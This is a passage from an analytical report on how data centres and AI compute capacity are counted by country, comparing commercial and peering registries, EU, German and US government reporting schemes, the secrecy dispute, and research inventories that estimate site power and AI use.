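Some counts also include sites that don't exist yet. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, used Data Center Map's records from February 2026. Their regional figures add up to 3,068 operating data centres and 1,556 sites that were under construction, planned or only land a company had bought. About a third of the listings were not yet running. 1440's *Explore a map of data centers worldwide* gives Data Center Map's American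 total in August 2026 as "over 4,500", which makes sense only if it includes unbuilt sites.

Adding planned sites changes how states rank. Georgia's 94 operating data centres put it 11th among American states, but it rises to fifth when its 141 planned ones are included. Seets and Radde found that 87% of operating data centres were in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones were in rural areas.

Duplicate entries inflate the counts in some directories. DC Hub's *Data Centers in United States* has 6,674 entries, the highest of these totals. In Albany, New York, it lists Cogent Albany, the IBM Building and three INOC sites twice each.

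| Source | American total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| PeeringDB (Mitchell) | 1,380 | public facilities where networks connect |
| Kadoa | 2,297 | sites in permits, public records and operators' lists |
| Data Center Map (Seets and Radde) | 3,068 | operating data centres |
| Data Center Map (Seets and Radde) | 4,624 | operating and planned data centres |
| Cloudscene | 5,427 | data centres, mainly colocation |
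| DC Hub | 6,674 | entries, with visible duplicates |

PeeringDB admits only places where networks interconnect, while Cloudscene is meant to help customers find any space for rent. This difference in definition can produce a fourfold gap between their counts even if neither is wrong. It isn't possible to say how much of the gap comes from definitions, how much from separate listings for tenants, and how much from stale or repeated entries.

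Totals from three registries show that these differences vary by country, so they don't cancel out when countries are compared. The Cloudscene figures are from November 2025 and the Data Center Map figures from January 2025.

| | PeeringDB | Cloudscene | Data Center Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,380 | 5,427 | 3,065 |
| Brazil | 348 | 197 | 161 |
| Germany | 330 | 529 | 407 |
| United Kingdom | 248 | 523 | 377 |
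| India | 245 | 153 | 253 |
| New Zealand | 93 | 83 | 53 |
| Hong Kong | about 70 | 122 | 83 |
| Mainland China | fewer than about 70 | 449 | 266 |

The United States has four times as many listings as Brazil in PeeringDB, 19 times as many in Data Center Map and 28 times as many in Cloudscene, so no single correction factor could convert one registry's counts into another's. Brazil ranks second in PeeringDB and 11th in both of the others. Its tradition of open peering, which Hernández credits for the size of its exchanges, probably explains its higher rank in PeeringDB, since networks that peer openly have good reason to register there.

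Similar world totals are less reassuring than they look, because they can contain different mixtures of countries. Fleck reports more than 11,700 data centres from Cloudscene, 1440 reports more than 12,250 from Data Center Map, and 451 Research, which sells a database that includes hyperscale and cryptocurrency sites, advertises more than 13,000. The American share is 46% in Cloudscene but about 37% in Data Center Map.

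### Exchange points by country

Exchanges are fewer than data centres and have their own names, so they should be easier to count. Packet Clearing House's *Report on Internet Exchange Point Locations*, updated in November 2025, lists exchanges in 161 countries and territories. The United States has 132, followed by Russia with 37, Brazil with 34, Australia with 30, Germany with 28, Argentina with 26, Indonesia with 25 and India with 24. The United Kingdom has 16, China 11 and Saudi Arabia 5. Argentina ranks above France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which probably does not reflect where computing capacity is.

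Vegoda found a gap between the registries' world totals, and it has not closed. Finch (2025), in *Internet Society Pulse*, reports that IXPDB listed 1,102 exchanges and PeeringDB listed 1,256 on the same day in September 2025. Packet Clearing House's directory had 1,205, but its country figures add up to 830, presumably because they leave out closed and planned exchanges.

It is also unclear what to count as one exchange, because an exchange can cover several cities. CyrusOne's exchange had sites in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Phoenix and San Antonio in 2014, but Euro-IX's database listed it only in Carrollton, the Texas suburb where the company had its headquarters. In other cases, one registry lists several exchanges where another lists one.

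### How well the exchange registries agree

Internet researchers use exchange records to map how networks connect, and have tested these records far more thoroughly than the lists of data-centre buildings. The most detailed comparison uses data that are now 12 years old. In *A Comparative Look into Public IXP Datasets*, Klöti, Ager and colleagues (2016) matched the exchanges listed in PeeringDB, Euro-IX's database and Packet Clearing House's directory, using data they captured on 19 September 2014.

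The registries shared no identifiers, and names were unreliable for matching exchanges between them. PeeringDB alone listed five exchanges called some version of "SIX", including ones in Seattle and Stavanger. Klöti and colleagues wrote software to propose matches based on names and locations. They then checked each match by hand.

PeeringDB, Euro-IX and Packet Clearing House together listed 673 active exchanges, of which 273 (41%) appeared in all three registries. PeeringDB had 480 of them, so the combined list was 40.2% longer than PeeringDB's. The combined list is imperfect because a missed match would count one exchange twice and some exchanges on it had probably closed. PeeringDB did not record whether an exchange was still running, and Euro-IX or Packet Clearing House had marked 28 of PeeringDB's entries as defunct. Only six of those 28 showed no participants in PeeringDB, and one still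 showed 43.

Klöti and colleagues also tested the registries' membership records, which list the networks that connect at each exchange, against outside evidence. Packet Clearing House keeps machines at many exchanges, where they connect to other members and log the routes those members announce. These logs showed 6,425 memberships at 77 exchanges. The three registries combined listed about 72% of them (the paper's introduction gives 75%), and PeeringDB alone listed 66%.

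The routing data was also incomplete. It included only about 56% of the memberships listed in the registries, partly because some networks don't connect to the machines that supplied the data, and perhaps also because some registry entries were out of date. Entries in the different registries matched more closely for the 77 exchanges than for others, so the registries' completeness worldwide was probably lower than 72%.

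A comparison with the exchanges' own websites in August 2015 gave better results. The combined registries had 94% of the memberships that the 20 largest exchanges published, and 85% of those published by 20 exchanges chosen at random. They also listed many memberships that the websites lacked.

For comparing countries, the uneven quality of the records is more worrying than their average quality. In Europe, 46% of the memberships recorded by either Euro-IX or PeeringDB appeared in both, compared with 28% in Asia-Pacific and 24% in Africa. The overlap was 74% for exchanges with at least 240 participants and 24% for those with fewer than 30. The records were therefore least reliable for places with small exchanges.

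Bolivia was an extreme case of missing data. A 2012 law required internet providers to exchange traffic within the country, and the six largest began to do so in November 2013. Carisimo, Galperin and Alvarez-Hamelin (2015), in *A new intrinsic way to measure IXP performance*, found almost no information about the new exchange in public databases, so they had to place their own measuring devices in Bolivian networks to study it.

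The registries were much more accurate in the details they recorded than in their coverage. Using data from January 2015, Nomikos and Dimitropoulos (2016), in *tralXroute*, compared the internet addresses that the registries listed for networks at exchanges with routing data from 87 exchange sites. The addresses were consistent for 93.4% of the memberships they could match in PeeringDB and 92.1% of those in Packet Clearing House's directory. They also cite an earlier study in which 99% of the correctly formatted addresses in PeeringDB matched those that operators' routers used.

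These results are compatible with those of Klöti and colleagues. Nomikos and Dimitropoulos could check an address only where both the registry and the routing data included the membership, so missing entries didn't lower the registry's measured accuracy. Operators also use the addresses to configure their routers, so a wrong address quickly causes trouble, while a building missing from the list doesn't stop any router from working.

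### Tests of PeeringDB's buildings

Klöti and colleagues examined PeeringDB's facilities only briefly. In 2014 PeeringDB listed 1,465 facilities worldwide, including 365 in the United States, 126 in Germany and 114 in the United Kingdom. The worldwide total was slightly more than the United States alone has now. Most of the facilities were not linked to any exchange, and 298 of the 499 exchanges didn't name the buildings they used.

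Nomikos, Gigis and colleagues (2018), in *O Peer, Where Art Thou?*, came closer to testing registry data on individual buildings. They needed to know where each network was to distinguish exchange members with equipment on site from those connecting from a distance. For CoreSite LA1, a building in Los Angeles, PeeringDB listed 108 networks that did not appear in the operator's own list. That was about 43% of the networks PeeringDB placed in the building, which implies a total of about 250.

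The study treats this as a sign of possible errors in PeeringDB but doesn't trace the cause. Some of the 108 may have moved out without updating their records. Others may have connected to the building remotely, through another company's line. Nomikos and colleagues found that 28% of members across 30 large exchanges connected remotely. CoreSite's list may also have been incomplete. One building is too small a sample to estimate an error rate for the whole registry, but this case shows that a long list of networks is poor evidence of how much equipment a site holds.

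They also found buildings missing from PeeringDB. The website of NL-IX, an exchange that spans several European countries, listed 17 data centres that its PeeringDB record lacked, or about 15% of its sites. Among the 50 exchanges with the most members, 48% had websites that listed buildings missing from their PeeringDB records. Nomikos and colleagues used Inflect's data to correct the location of 308 of the 1,078 facilities in their dataset, or 29%. They don't report how far off the original locations were. A small error makes no difference to a country total, but it could lead someone to identify the wrong building on a satellite image.

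PeeringDB's records closely matched exchanges' websites where researchers could compare the two. Of 22,146 addresses that PeeringDB listed for networks' connections at exchanges, only 62 (0.28%) conflicted with the websites.

### Evidence since 2022

More recent studies have mostly checked the registries as part of research on other questions. Loye and colleagues reported in 2022 that exchanges' software now uploads most of the data, and found that errors in port speeds had become rarer since 2019 and no longer lasted long. In earlier data, a single Australian network erroneously listed ports a hundred times larger than those of Akamai, a global company that delivers web content, and this visibly inflated the world total from 2014 to 2016.

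Loye and colleagues also tested whether the entries were consistent with each other. At any exchange, the traffic that networks send must equal the traffic they receive. They combined each network's port speed with whether the network said it mostly sends or receives traffic, and found that sent and received traffic balanced on average, though individual exchanges varied. This supports the port records, but the result would be much the same if some networks or buildings were missing from the registry.

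PeeringDB lists only some networks. *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning (2025)* compares it with a ranking by the research group CAIDA. In June 2024 PeeringDB had 30,504 networks and the ranking had 76,351, so PeeringDB covered at most 40% of the networks in the ranking. Many of the missing networks probably have no interest in peering, and their absence is little evidence of how well PeeringDB covers the larger ones.

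Coverage of exchanges looks better when measured by capacity than by number. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), a study of internet traffic, found that 76 of 1,065 exchanges in PeeringDB had no port speeds listed. Manual checks suggested that these were typically small, scattered or inactive. A registry can miss many small exchanges and still include most of the world's exchange capacity. This does not necessarily apply to AI compute, because PeeringDB's definition excludes the largest AI campuses.

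Researchers still rely on the registry despite these limits. *A hop away from everywhere* (2023) acknowledges inaccurate records and "potentially biased coverage", but uses PeeringDB because earlier studies had found it representative of the network. Those studies tested networks and their connections, so their findings are a reasonable basis for using the data to study long-distance internet links, but not for using it to locate accelerators.

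*Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), an audit of the resilience of internet connections, takes the buildings and exchanges of 47 network operators from PeeringDB's August 2026 records. It usefully treats each source as evidence only of what that source records. PeeringDB lists where operators say they are present, so the audit doesn't treat it as proof of the route that traffic takes.

These audits compare lists of exchanges, memberships, internet addresses, port speeds and, in a few cases, buildings, but none of them tests for AI compute. Even a fully correct PeeringDB record of CoreSite LA1 would show which networks connect there but not how many accelerators the building contains, if any.

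## What governments require data centres to report

Governments can require companies to report the private campuses that PeeringDB leaves out. The European Union has done so since 2024, Germany has its own register, and the United States proposed a national survey in November 2026. All three come from energy policy, so they mainly cover electricity, water and heat.

### The European Union's scheme

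The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centres disclose their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, including sites that serve only their owner. Installed IT power demand is the combined nominal demand of a site's servers, storage and network equipment. At 1.45 kilowatts per H100, the threshold is equivalent to about 345 chips, so any cluster big enough to affect a national total is well above it. The Directive exempts data centres used for defence or civil protection.

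Reports are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. A campus that opened in January 2026 therefore does not have to report until May 2027. The Commission sees every site's record, and each member state sees the records for sites in its territory. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

| | Reported for each site | Published for each country |
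|---|---|---|
| Location | municipality | no |
| Opening date | month and year | no |
| IT power | yes | total, and number of sites in each size class |
| Floor area | yes | no |
| Energy and water use | yes | totals |
| Backup for power and cooling | yes | no |
| Server performance | new servers only | no |
| Number and type of accelerators | no | no |

A national total for IT power is a large improvement on a count of addresses. In the invented example above, every site in both countries is over the threshold, including the 300-megawatt campus that no registry listed. The published totals would be 240 megawatts for country A's 120 sites and 312 megawatts for country B's seven, so country B would correctly rank first. But it would appear to have only 1.3 times as much capacity as country A, when it has about 40 times as many chips.

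Size classes, combined with a country's total, give a rough idea of how concentrated the power is, which a count of listings can't. The top class is "more than 10 megawatts", so it includes both a 12-megawatt building and a 300-megawatt campus. Suppose a country reports 600 megawatts in total, from 40 sites of 0.5 to 1 megawatt, 30 of 1 to 2 megawatts, 25 of 2 to 10 megawatts and five of more than 10. The 95 smaller sites must have 100 to 350 megawatts in total. That leaves 250 to 500 megawatts for the five largest, or 50 to 100 megawatts each on average.

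However, the totals mix two measures. An operator that can't determine the demand of its installed equipment may instead report the maximum load the building could support, which could be twice as high for a half-empty colocation data centre. The operator has to state which measure it used, but the published total doesn't separate them.

The number of sites still depends partly on how a site is defined, as it does in the directories, because a campus can contain several data centres that report separately. Total IT power is the better figure to compare because it stays the same however a campus is divided.

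### What the European data leave out

The field that seems closest to computing capacity, server performance, uses ratings from SERT, a standard test of server efficiency, and doesn't measure AI compute. Operators may look up a server's rating in a table by the part number of its CPU, the main processor. This method gives a server with eight H100s the same rating as one with the same CPU and no accelerators. Operators have to report server performance only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from EUDCA, the industry's European trade association.

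There is also no field for what the machines do. Officials with access to the site records could reasonably guess which sites run AI by dividing each site's IT power by its computer-room floor area, since AI racks use much more power in the same space. Outside researchers can't do this even for a whole country, because the Commission doesn't publish floor area.

Reporting is compulsory, but it is hard to judge how complete the data are. The Commission publishes the number of data centres that reported. Calculating a compliance rate also requires the number that should have reported, which the database can't supply because it contains only the sites that filed. Commercial directories are a poor substitute, since many of their listings have no power figure and nobody can tell which sites exceed 500 kilowatts. A low national total may therefore mean that a country has little capacity or that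 many of its operators didn't file.

The first round of reports, due by 15 September 2024, could be expected to have gaps. EUDCA told operators that they had to report even if their country had not yet written the Directive into national law, so some had to report before their government had set up a way to collect the data. The regulation also let operators omit energy and water figures that they couldn't gather for technical reasons, but they still had to report IT power. The Uptime Institute (2025) found several shortcomings in the process and asked for changes to the regulation, the database or the guidance.

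The Commission hired consultants to assess the quality and completeness of the 2024 data, and used the assessment to revise the scheme. The consultants' work led to EY's *First Technical Report* (2025). A March 2026 draft of the revised rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), drops the data-traffic fields, which parts of the industry had struggled to fill in. It also sets a stricter reporting timetable and lets smaller data centres and those under construction report voluntarily. If the Commission includes these data centres in its published count, the count could rise without any new capacity, as happens in directories that list planned sites.

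The main change is a public label for each site. The European Commission published the rules on 21 September 2026 as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise them, and the first labels are expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). In the March draft, the database automatically generates a label for every data centre that reports, with grades for power usage effectiveness and water usage effectiveness.

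These grades are ratios, so a 1-megawatt site and a 300-megawatt site can have the same grade. The label also doesn't cover the efficiency of the IT equipment, an omission that the Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises. The labels could still be useful for testing registries. If the labels are easy to collect, they will form a list of named European data centres above a known size, which researchers could compare with PeeringDB site by site.

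### Germany's register

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act has required data centres to report since November 2023, before the EU had settled its own rules. Operators file through a national register. According to a guide by the law firm CMS, *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, the government postponed the first deadline, 15 May 2024, by three months because the EU regulation was late, and planned to start accepting data on 21 June.

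*Development of a register for data centres in Germany* (2025), a report for the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), describes a project to design the register and a rating system. The idea of a register came partly from research on how to help customers choose efficient sites, so the project concentrated on colocation and hosting companies rather than on campuses that AI companies build for themselves.

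The German rules are moving closer to the EU's. The 2023 act covers data centres with a connected load of 300 kilowatts or more. On 24 June 2026, the federal cabinet adopted a draft amendment that would cover only those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power (GÖRG, *Nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, 2026). The number of German data centres required to report would then fall even if none closed. The effect on the total power covered would be small, and the effect on the AI compute covered would probably be negligible.

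Most of the argument over the amendment concerns efficiency. Bitkom, an industry association, complained in *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) that the German duties, including reporting, went far beyond what EU law requires. Eberhardt and Burtscher (2026), in *Wirtschaftsministerium sägt am Energieeffizienz-Gesetz*, research for two campaign groups, accused the economics ministry of weakening the act to benefit large technology companies.

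### Surveys in the United States

The United States does not yet collect comparable data nationally, and its main government-funded estimate comes from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts with shipments of IT equipment, estimates how much electricity each device uses in a year, and adds the results of cooling simulations. Three commercial research firms, Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation, supplied the input data.

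The central estimate is that American data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. A model based on shipments can treat AI servers differently from ordinary ones, which isn't possible with the published European totals. But a national estimate doesn't show how much equipment is at a particular address.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, began collecting data from sites in 2026. In March, the EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots covering Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre, so a company with many could take part by describing only one. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA said the pilots had to be voluntary under the type of federal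 clearance it was using. It also said it planned a mandatory survey (quoted in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

The EIA then proposed a national survey on 27 November. Form EIA-872 would cover every American data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The EIA plans to run the survey in 2027 and publish only aggregate results. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether answering would be mandatory. The pilots included questions about servers, so the final form could include questions about accelerators, but the proposal does not commit the EIA to that.

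The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year to its survey. The similarity to PeeringDB's count of 1,380 American facilities is probably a coincidence, since the two cover different kinds of site. If each response covers one site, the survey would cover fewer than half as many sites as Data Center Map, which lists 3,068 operating data centres. Sites below 1 megawatt could account for much of the difference.

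American and European totals would also differ because the EIA's threshold refers to the capacity a building was designed for, while the EU's refers to the equipment installed in it. A new building designed for 5 megawatts with only 400 kilowatts of equipment would be in the American survey but not in the European database.

Electricity suppliers can also help find large sites, because a company can't draw 300 megawatts from the grid without its utility knowing. On 1 December 2026 Congress passed an act that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its survey of the electricity industry, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report describes a federal decision that requires utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. The decision covers PJM, the grid for much of the eastern United States,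 among other areas. Few data centres are that large, but those few probably hold most of the country's AI compute. The register would also include other heavy users of electricity, and it might omit a campus with its own power plant.

### The dispute over secrecy

Article 5(5) of the EU regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all information about individual data centres confidential. It also blocks freedom-of-information requests. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the clause to lobbying by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. They requested it during a consultation in January 2024, and the final wording differs from their request by only a couple of words, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

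AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* reports that DigitalEurope said it was worried that competitors and campaigners would use such requests to obtain site data. A competitor could divide a colocation site's yearly IT energy use by its installed power to see how hard the equipment is working, and compare yearly reports to see how fast the building is filling up. In its consultation paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for additional safeguards specifically for floor area, installed power, data traffic, and the amount of data stored and processed. Installed power is the most useful item for estimating AI compute.

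American companies have made a similar argument in court. In 2024 the EIA began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, and an industry group sued, partly because some questions covered proprietary data. The EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy what it had collected, Utility Dive reports. That precedent helps explain why the agency started with voluntary pilots and is now going through a full public comment period.

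There is also a security case for secrecy, though it applies to different fields. A saboteur would care more about how much backup a site has for its power and cooling than about its floor area, and a database with that information for every large European data centre would attract hackers. The Uptime Institute notes that in February 2025 the Commission repeated its assurances about confidentiality and cybersecurity. But the secrecy clause cites only commercial interests.

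Confidential filing meets most of these objections. Governments get the site records without revealing them to competitors or attackers, and the published totals are enough to compare countries' IT power. The EIA proposes the same arrangement, under a federal law that protects statistical data. But in a small country with one very large site, anyone could estimate that site's size from the national total. The EU scheme withholds averages for groups of fewer than three data centres, but this minimum doesn't apply to total power.

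Critics of the EU clause object mainly to how much it covers. The Directive requires operators to publish information about their sites except where the law protects it as a secret, but the regulation treats everything in the database as secret, including names and opening dates that commercial directories already publish. Legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that this could violate the EU's transparency rules. In May 2026, members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to scrap the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*).

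The industry's reasons for confidentiality are strongest for backup arrangements and yearly energy use, and weakest for a site's name and approximate size. Many colocation companies advertise their megawatts to attract customers, and large AI campuses are visible in satellite images. Publishing each site's name and size class would reveal little that a determined competitor couldn't find out, and would let outsiders check which large campuses are missing from a country's total.

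## Inventories that add power capacity and signs of AI use

Governments that collect power figures for individual data centres publish only totals, so researchers who want records for each site have to assemble their own. They usually start from commercial directories and add information from operators, utilities, planning documents and aerial photographs. Most of these inventories estimate only each site's power capacity, but a recent one also tries to identify which sites run AI.

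### Counting data centres by size

In *Compute at Scale*, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. They added up the sites that the big technology companies reported and checked the result against data centres' worldwide power consumption. From this estimate they inferred another 400 or so data centres of 10 to 100 megawatts, but that figure was very uncertain, with a 70% confidence interval of 225 to 1,100.

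They thought that sites of 10 to 100 megawatts were the most likely to house the AI clusters of the time. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with about 13,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, needed only about 10 megawatts. By their figures, just 2% to 5% of the world's data centres were large enough for such a machine, so almost all the sites in even a complete list of addresses would have been too small.

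Pilz and Heim did not try to separate AI sites from others, which they considered infeasible because the industry made no such distinction. They used megawatts as a proxy for computing capacity, but warned that a site's stated figure may include backup power. Floor area is even harder to interpret, since a published figure can refer to the whole campus, the building or only the rooms that hold computers.

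They put roughly a third of data centres in the United States, 25% in Europe and 20% in China. In most of their sources, the United Kingdom and Germany ranked above China, but they suspected that many Chinese data centres were missing from the public data. The same problem affects later inventories.

### Colocation capacity by income group

The simplest improvement on a count of sites is to add up their megawatts. The World Bank did this in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, using June 2025 data on colocation data centres from the research firm TeleGeography. High-income countries had 77% of the world's colocation capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18% and lower-middle-income countries 5%. Low-income countries, with 9% of the world's population, had less than 0.1%.

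| | Share of colocation sites | Share of colocation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 39% |
| Other high-income countries | 47% | 38% |
| China | 11% | 7% |
| Other middle- and low-income countries | 17% | 16% |

Rich countries as a group have similar shares of sites (73%) and capacity (77%), but the two measures can differ widely for individual countries. The United States has 2.4 times as many colocation sites as China but about 5.6 times as much capacity, so its average site has more than twice the capacity.

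The World Bank calls its findings "just indicative" because companies guard this information and countries don't measure it in a standard way. The megawatt figures cover all computing in colocation buildings and leave out the campuses that hyperscalers own. In 2023, Pilz and Heim had the impression that most large AI clusters were in company-owned data centres. If that is still true, the colocation figures omit most large AI clusters.

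Supercomputers give some idea of how the shares might change with a measure closer to AI compute. In June 2025, high-income countries had 86% of the machines on the Top500 list and 97% of the list's total performance. The World Bank thinks China's 2% share of performance is probably too low.

### Estimating power from floor area

When an operator doesn't publish a site's power, researchers can estimate it from the size of the building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) started with 675 American sites from Baxtel, whose founder, Eric Bell, co-wrote the study. The team converted each address to a point on a roof and matched it to a building outline in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. They then checked aerial photographs for signs of a hyperscale data centre, such as large uniform buildings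 and visible electrical equipment. This left 403 sites with a usable floor area.

These sites had an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, or about 1,600 watts per square metre of building. A building of 25,000 square metres would therefore have about 40 megawatts:

25,000 m² × 1,600 W/m² = 40,000,000 W = 40 MW

Individual buildings vary a lot around this average. In the climate category with the most sites, the middle half of buildings had between 1,160 and 2,100 watts per square metre. For a building of 25,000 square metres, that is 29 to 52.5 megawatts.

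Guidi and colleagues already had power figures for 397 of their 403 sites. They trained a model on those sites to predict power from floor area, climate and local grid region, and used it for the other six. In one test on sites held back from training, the predictions were wrong by 8.1 megawatts on average, about a fifth of the average site's capacity. The model's accuracy depended on which sites they held back, especially when they excluded a whole climate category. Applying the American average to buildings in another country would probably produce larger errors.

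Floor area also probably understates the power of AI sites, because new AI halls fit much more power into the same space than older cloud halls. A roof outline understates the floor area of any building with several storeys. Guidi and colleagues say they can't distinguish AI from general computing in their data. Outsiders can't check the individual sites, because the researchers received the data under an agreement that forbids them to release it.

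The estimates do show that data centres' power use is concentrated in hyperscale sites. An earlier study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), found that 2,132 American data centres of all kinds used more than 4% of the country's electricity. The 403 hyperscale sites used about 1.8% on the later study's central assumptions. The periods and methods differ, but on these figures the hyperscale sites used up to 45% as much electricity as the 2,132 data centres, with about a fifth as many sites.

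### Looking for evidence of AI

*Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of how AI's demand for power affects the grid, uses a dataset from the company Aterio that labels each data centre by its main use, with AI as one of the categories. These labels are a convenient way to find AI sites, but they don't show accelerators in buildings used mainly for something else.

Xie and Suh (2026) described a method for inferring AI use from public evidence in the journal *Energy and AI*. Xie, Bistline and colleagues used this method in a follow-up paper, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), to map the greenhouse gas emissions of AI data centres.

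The researchers collected 14,939 web pages from operators, governments, utilities and other public sources, and used commercial directories to find sites and cross-check details. After merging duplicate records and grouping the buildings of each campus, they had 9,946 facilities worldwide. A separate search for evidence of AI produced 2,280 records about 451 candidates. Only 181 candidates met the requirement for evidence of AI hardware, AI workloads or infrastructure built for AI at that particular site.

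Those 181 are less than 2% of the inventory. To find others, Xie and Suh looked for sites with similar physical characteristics:

- power capacity and the size of the facility
- power per rack
- the cooling system, and whether it uses liquid
- power usage effectiveness

Size can indicate AI use because most older data centres are small, typically 1 to 2 megawatts or less according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). But a large site may run ordinary cloud services, and a supercomputer for weather forecasting may have dense racks with liquid cooling. Xie and Suh therefore used rules that combine different kinds of signal. A hypothetical rule is "more than 50 megawatts, with liquid cooling". They call a site AI-oriented if there is direct evidence of AI or if it satisfies the rules, even if it also does other work.

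### Learning from confirmed sites alone

A computer model normally learns to tell two groups apart from examples of both. Xie and Suh had examples of AI sites but no reliable examples of sites without AI, because operators seldom announce that a building contains no accelerators. The 9,765 facilities without confirmed evidence of AI use were an unknown mix of ordinary sites and undocumented AI sites. Statisticians call this problem positive-unlabelled learning.

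Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. The same applies to data centres without published evidence of AI:

share of sites with confirmed AI = share of sites that run AI × share of AI sites with public evidence

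The inventory has 181 sites with confirmed AI use, about 1.8% of the total. The true share would be 1.8% if every AI site had public evidence, but 18% if only one in ten did. To estimate it, a researcher needs outside information or an assumption about which AI sites leave evidence.

The usual assumption is that every AI site is equally likely to have evidence that confirms it. Bekker and Davis show that, under this assumption, a model that treats every unconfirmed site as a non-AI site still ranks sites in the right order, because it underestimates all their probabilities by the same factor. For example, if one AI site in five has evidence, a site with a 50% chance of running AI gets a score of 10%, and one with a 20% chance gets 4%. Dividing the scores by one fifth restores the correct probabilities.

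Data centres almost certainly don't meet this assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often the easiest to obtain or the most obvious. A company has much more reason to publicise a huge AI campus than a few GPU racks in a rented hall. A model trained on publicised campuses will be good at finding more of them but may miss accelerators in ordinary buildings. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for this kind of bias improves a model's classifications even when nobody knows exactly how the bias arises. However, this adjustment can't make up for a type of site that never appears among the confirmed examples.

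### Testing the rules

Xie and Suh trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a model made of many short sequences of yes-or-no questions, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then reduced its patterns to simple threshold rules and tested these on companies left out of the training data. This matters because one operator's sites often share a design, so a model could otherwise score well by recognising the operator.

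They measured each rule's success with an enrichment ratio:

enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share of confirmed AI sites in the whole test group

Suppose the test group has 1,000 sites, of which 20 (2%) are confirmed AI sites. A rule selects 50 sites, and 10 of them (20%) are confirmed. The rule's enrichment is 20% ÷ 2% = 10. A rule that picked sites at random would have an enrichment of about 1.

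The ratio does not directly measure AI use at the other 40 sites that the rule selected. If a third of all AI sites have public evidence, whatever their design, the test group contains 60 AI sites and the rule selected 30 of them. AI sites then make up 60% of the selected sites and 6% of the whole group, so the true enrichment is also 10.

The result changes if sites that match the rule are better publicised. Suppose half of the AI sites that match it have evidence of AI use, but only a quarter of the other AI sites do. The ten confirmed sites in the selection then represent 20 AI sites, and the ten outside it represent 40. AI sites make up 40% of the selection and 6% of the whole group, so the true enrichment is 6.7. The measured figure would still be 10, because it counts only confirmed sites.

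A high enrichment ratio therefore shows that a rule is good at finding sites like those with public evidence, so Xie and colleagues describe the model as a screen that concentrates the evidence, not as a test that sorts sites into AI and non-AI.

### Borderline sites and estimates of power

Some sites are so close to the boundary of the AI group that a small change could move them in or out. To give each of these an inclusion weight, Xie and Suh ran 5,000 trials with random disturbances and recorded how often the site ended up in the core AI group. A 100-megawatt site that did so in 3,500 trials has a weight of 3,500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.7 and adds 70 megawatts to the total. Confirmed sites have a weight of 1.

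The weight shows how firmly the method classifies a site, but even a firm classification can be wrong. For example, a weather-forecasting supercomputer could land in the AI group in nearly every trial. Xie and colleagues warn against reading a weight of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the site runs AI, or as the share of its electricity that AI uses.

Giving confirmed sites full weight can also mislead, because a site counts in full even if AI uses only part of it. A 100-megawatt campus with 20 megawatts of accelerators adds 100 megawatts to the total. Mixed sites therefore make the total too high, while undocumented AI sites make it too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out within a country.

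The inventory also needs a power figure for each site. Xie and Suh ranked nine ways of obtaining one and used the best available. Reported IT power and validated figures for the whole site come first. Otherwise, they reconstructed the figure from racks, floor space, buildings or accelerators. For example:

- 500 racks × 8 kilowatts = 4 megawatts
- 2,000 m² of computer rooms × 1,600 W/m² = 3.2 megawatts
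- 16,000 accelerators × 1.45 kilowatts = 23.2 megawatts

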